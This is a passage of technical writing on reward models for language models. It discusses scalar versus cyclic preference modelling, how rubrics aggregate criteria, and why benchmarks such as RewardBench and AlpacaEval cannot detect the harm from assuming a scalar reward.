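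Many newer reward models write an explanation before judging responses. Those that compare two responses and pick one assume neither a scalar reward nor transitivity. Models that score each response separately still put responses on a single scale, as Bradley–Terry does, but they don't assume its logistic curve.

The same distinction applies to rubrics, which list criteria for a good response. Adding up a response's points across the criteria gives a scalar. If each answer in the example above gets 3, 2 and 1 points for its strongest, middle and weakest quality, all three total 6 and tie. Comparing the answers in pairs by which one wins on more criteria gives a cycle instead.

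Models that can represent cyclic preferences have so far shown no clear advantage in accuracy. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, ordinary Bradley–Terry scored 91.5% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for models that only named the better response and 88.1% for models that wrote a justification first, though the comparison used fewer than 7,000 training pairs. On the benchmark of human preferences that Liu and colleagues used, their 8B scalar model scored 70.6%, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o and 66.3% for J1, a 70B model that reasons before it judges. The training data for these models differed greatly, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the scalar assumption.

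### What the benchmarks can detect

A RewardBench item has one better and one worse response, and a RewardBench 2 item usually has one correct response out of four. Some scalar reward can always score perfectly on such labels, since it only has to rank correct responses above incorrect ones. These tests therefore don't require a model that can represent cyclic preferences. If such a model scores higher, it must have learned better from the training data. Its cyclic part may have absorbed inconsistent labels that would otherwise distort the reward, but extra parameters or better tuning could also explain the improvement.

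Tests of trained policies have a similar limit. AlpacaEval measures a policy's win rate against one fixed opponent. Even if preferences are cyclic, each response has a definite probability of beating that opponent's answer. This probability is a scalar reward, and a policy that maximizes it gets the best possible score.

Benchmark scores also depend on who decided which answer is better. On difficult chat questions, the best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* came within 2.2 points of a leading competitor when people had chosen the correct answer, but was 10.8 to 19.2 points behind when GPT-4 had chosen it, possibly because the competitor's training data included GPT-4's judgements. Liu and colleagues found that raising a model's RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably improve its results on other benchmarks. A one-point gain from a new preference model is therefore weak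 evidence that it is better.

A benchmark that measures the harm from misspecification would need several responses to each prompt, repeated judgements of every pair and a record of who made each judgement. It would also need to compare each policy with more than one opponent, because when preferences are cyclic, a policy that beats one opponent can still lose to another.
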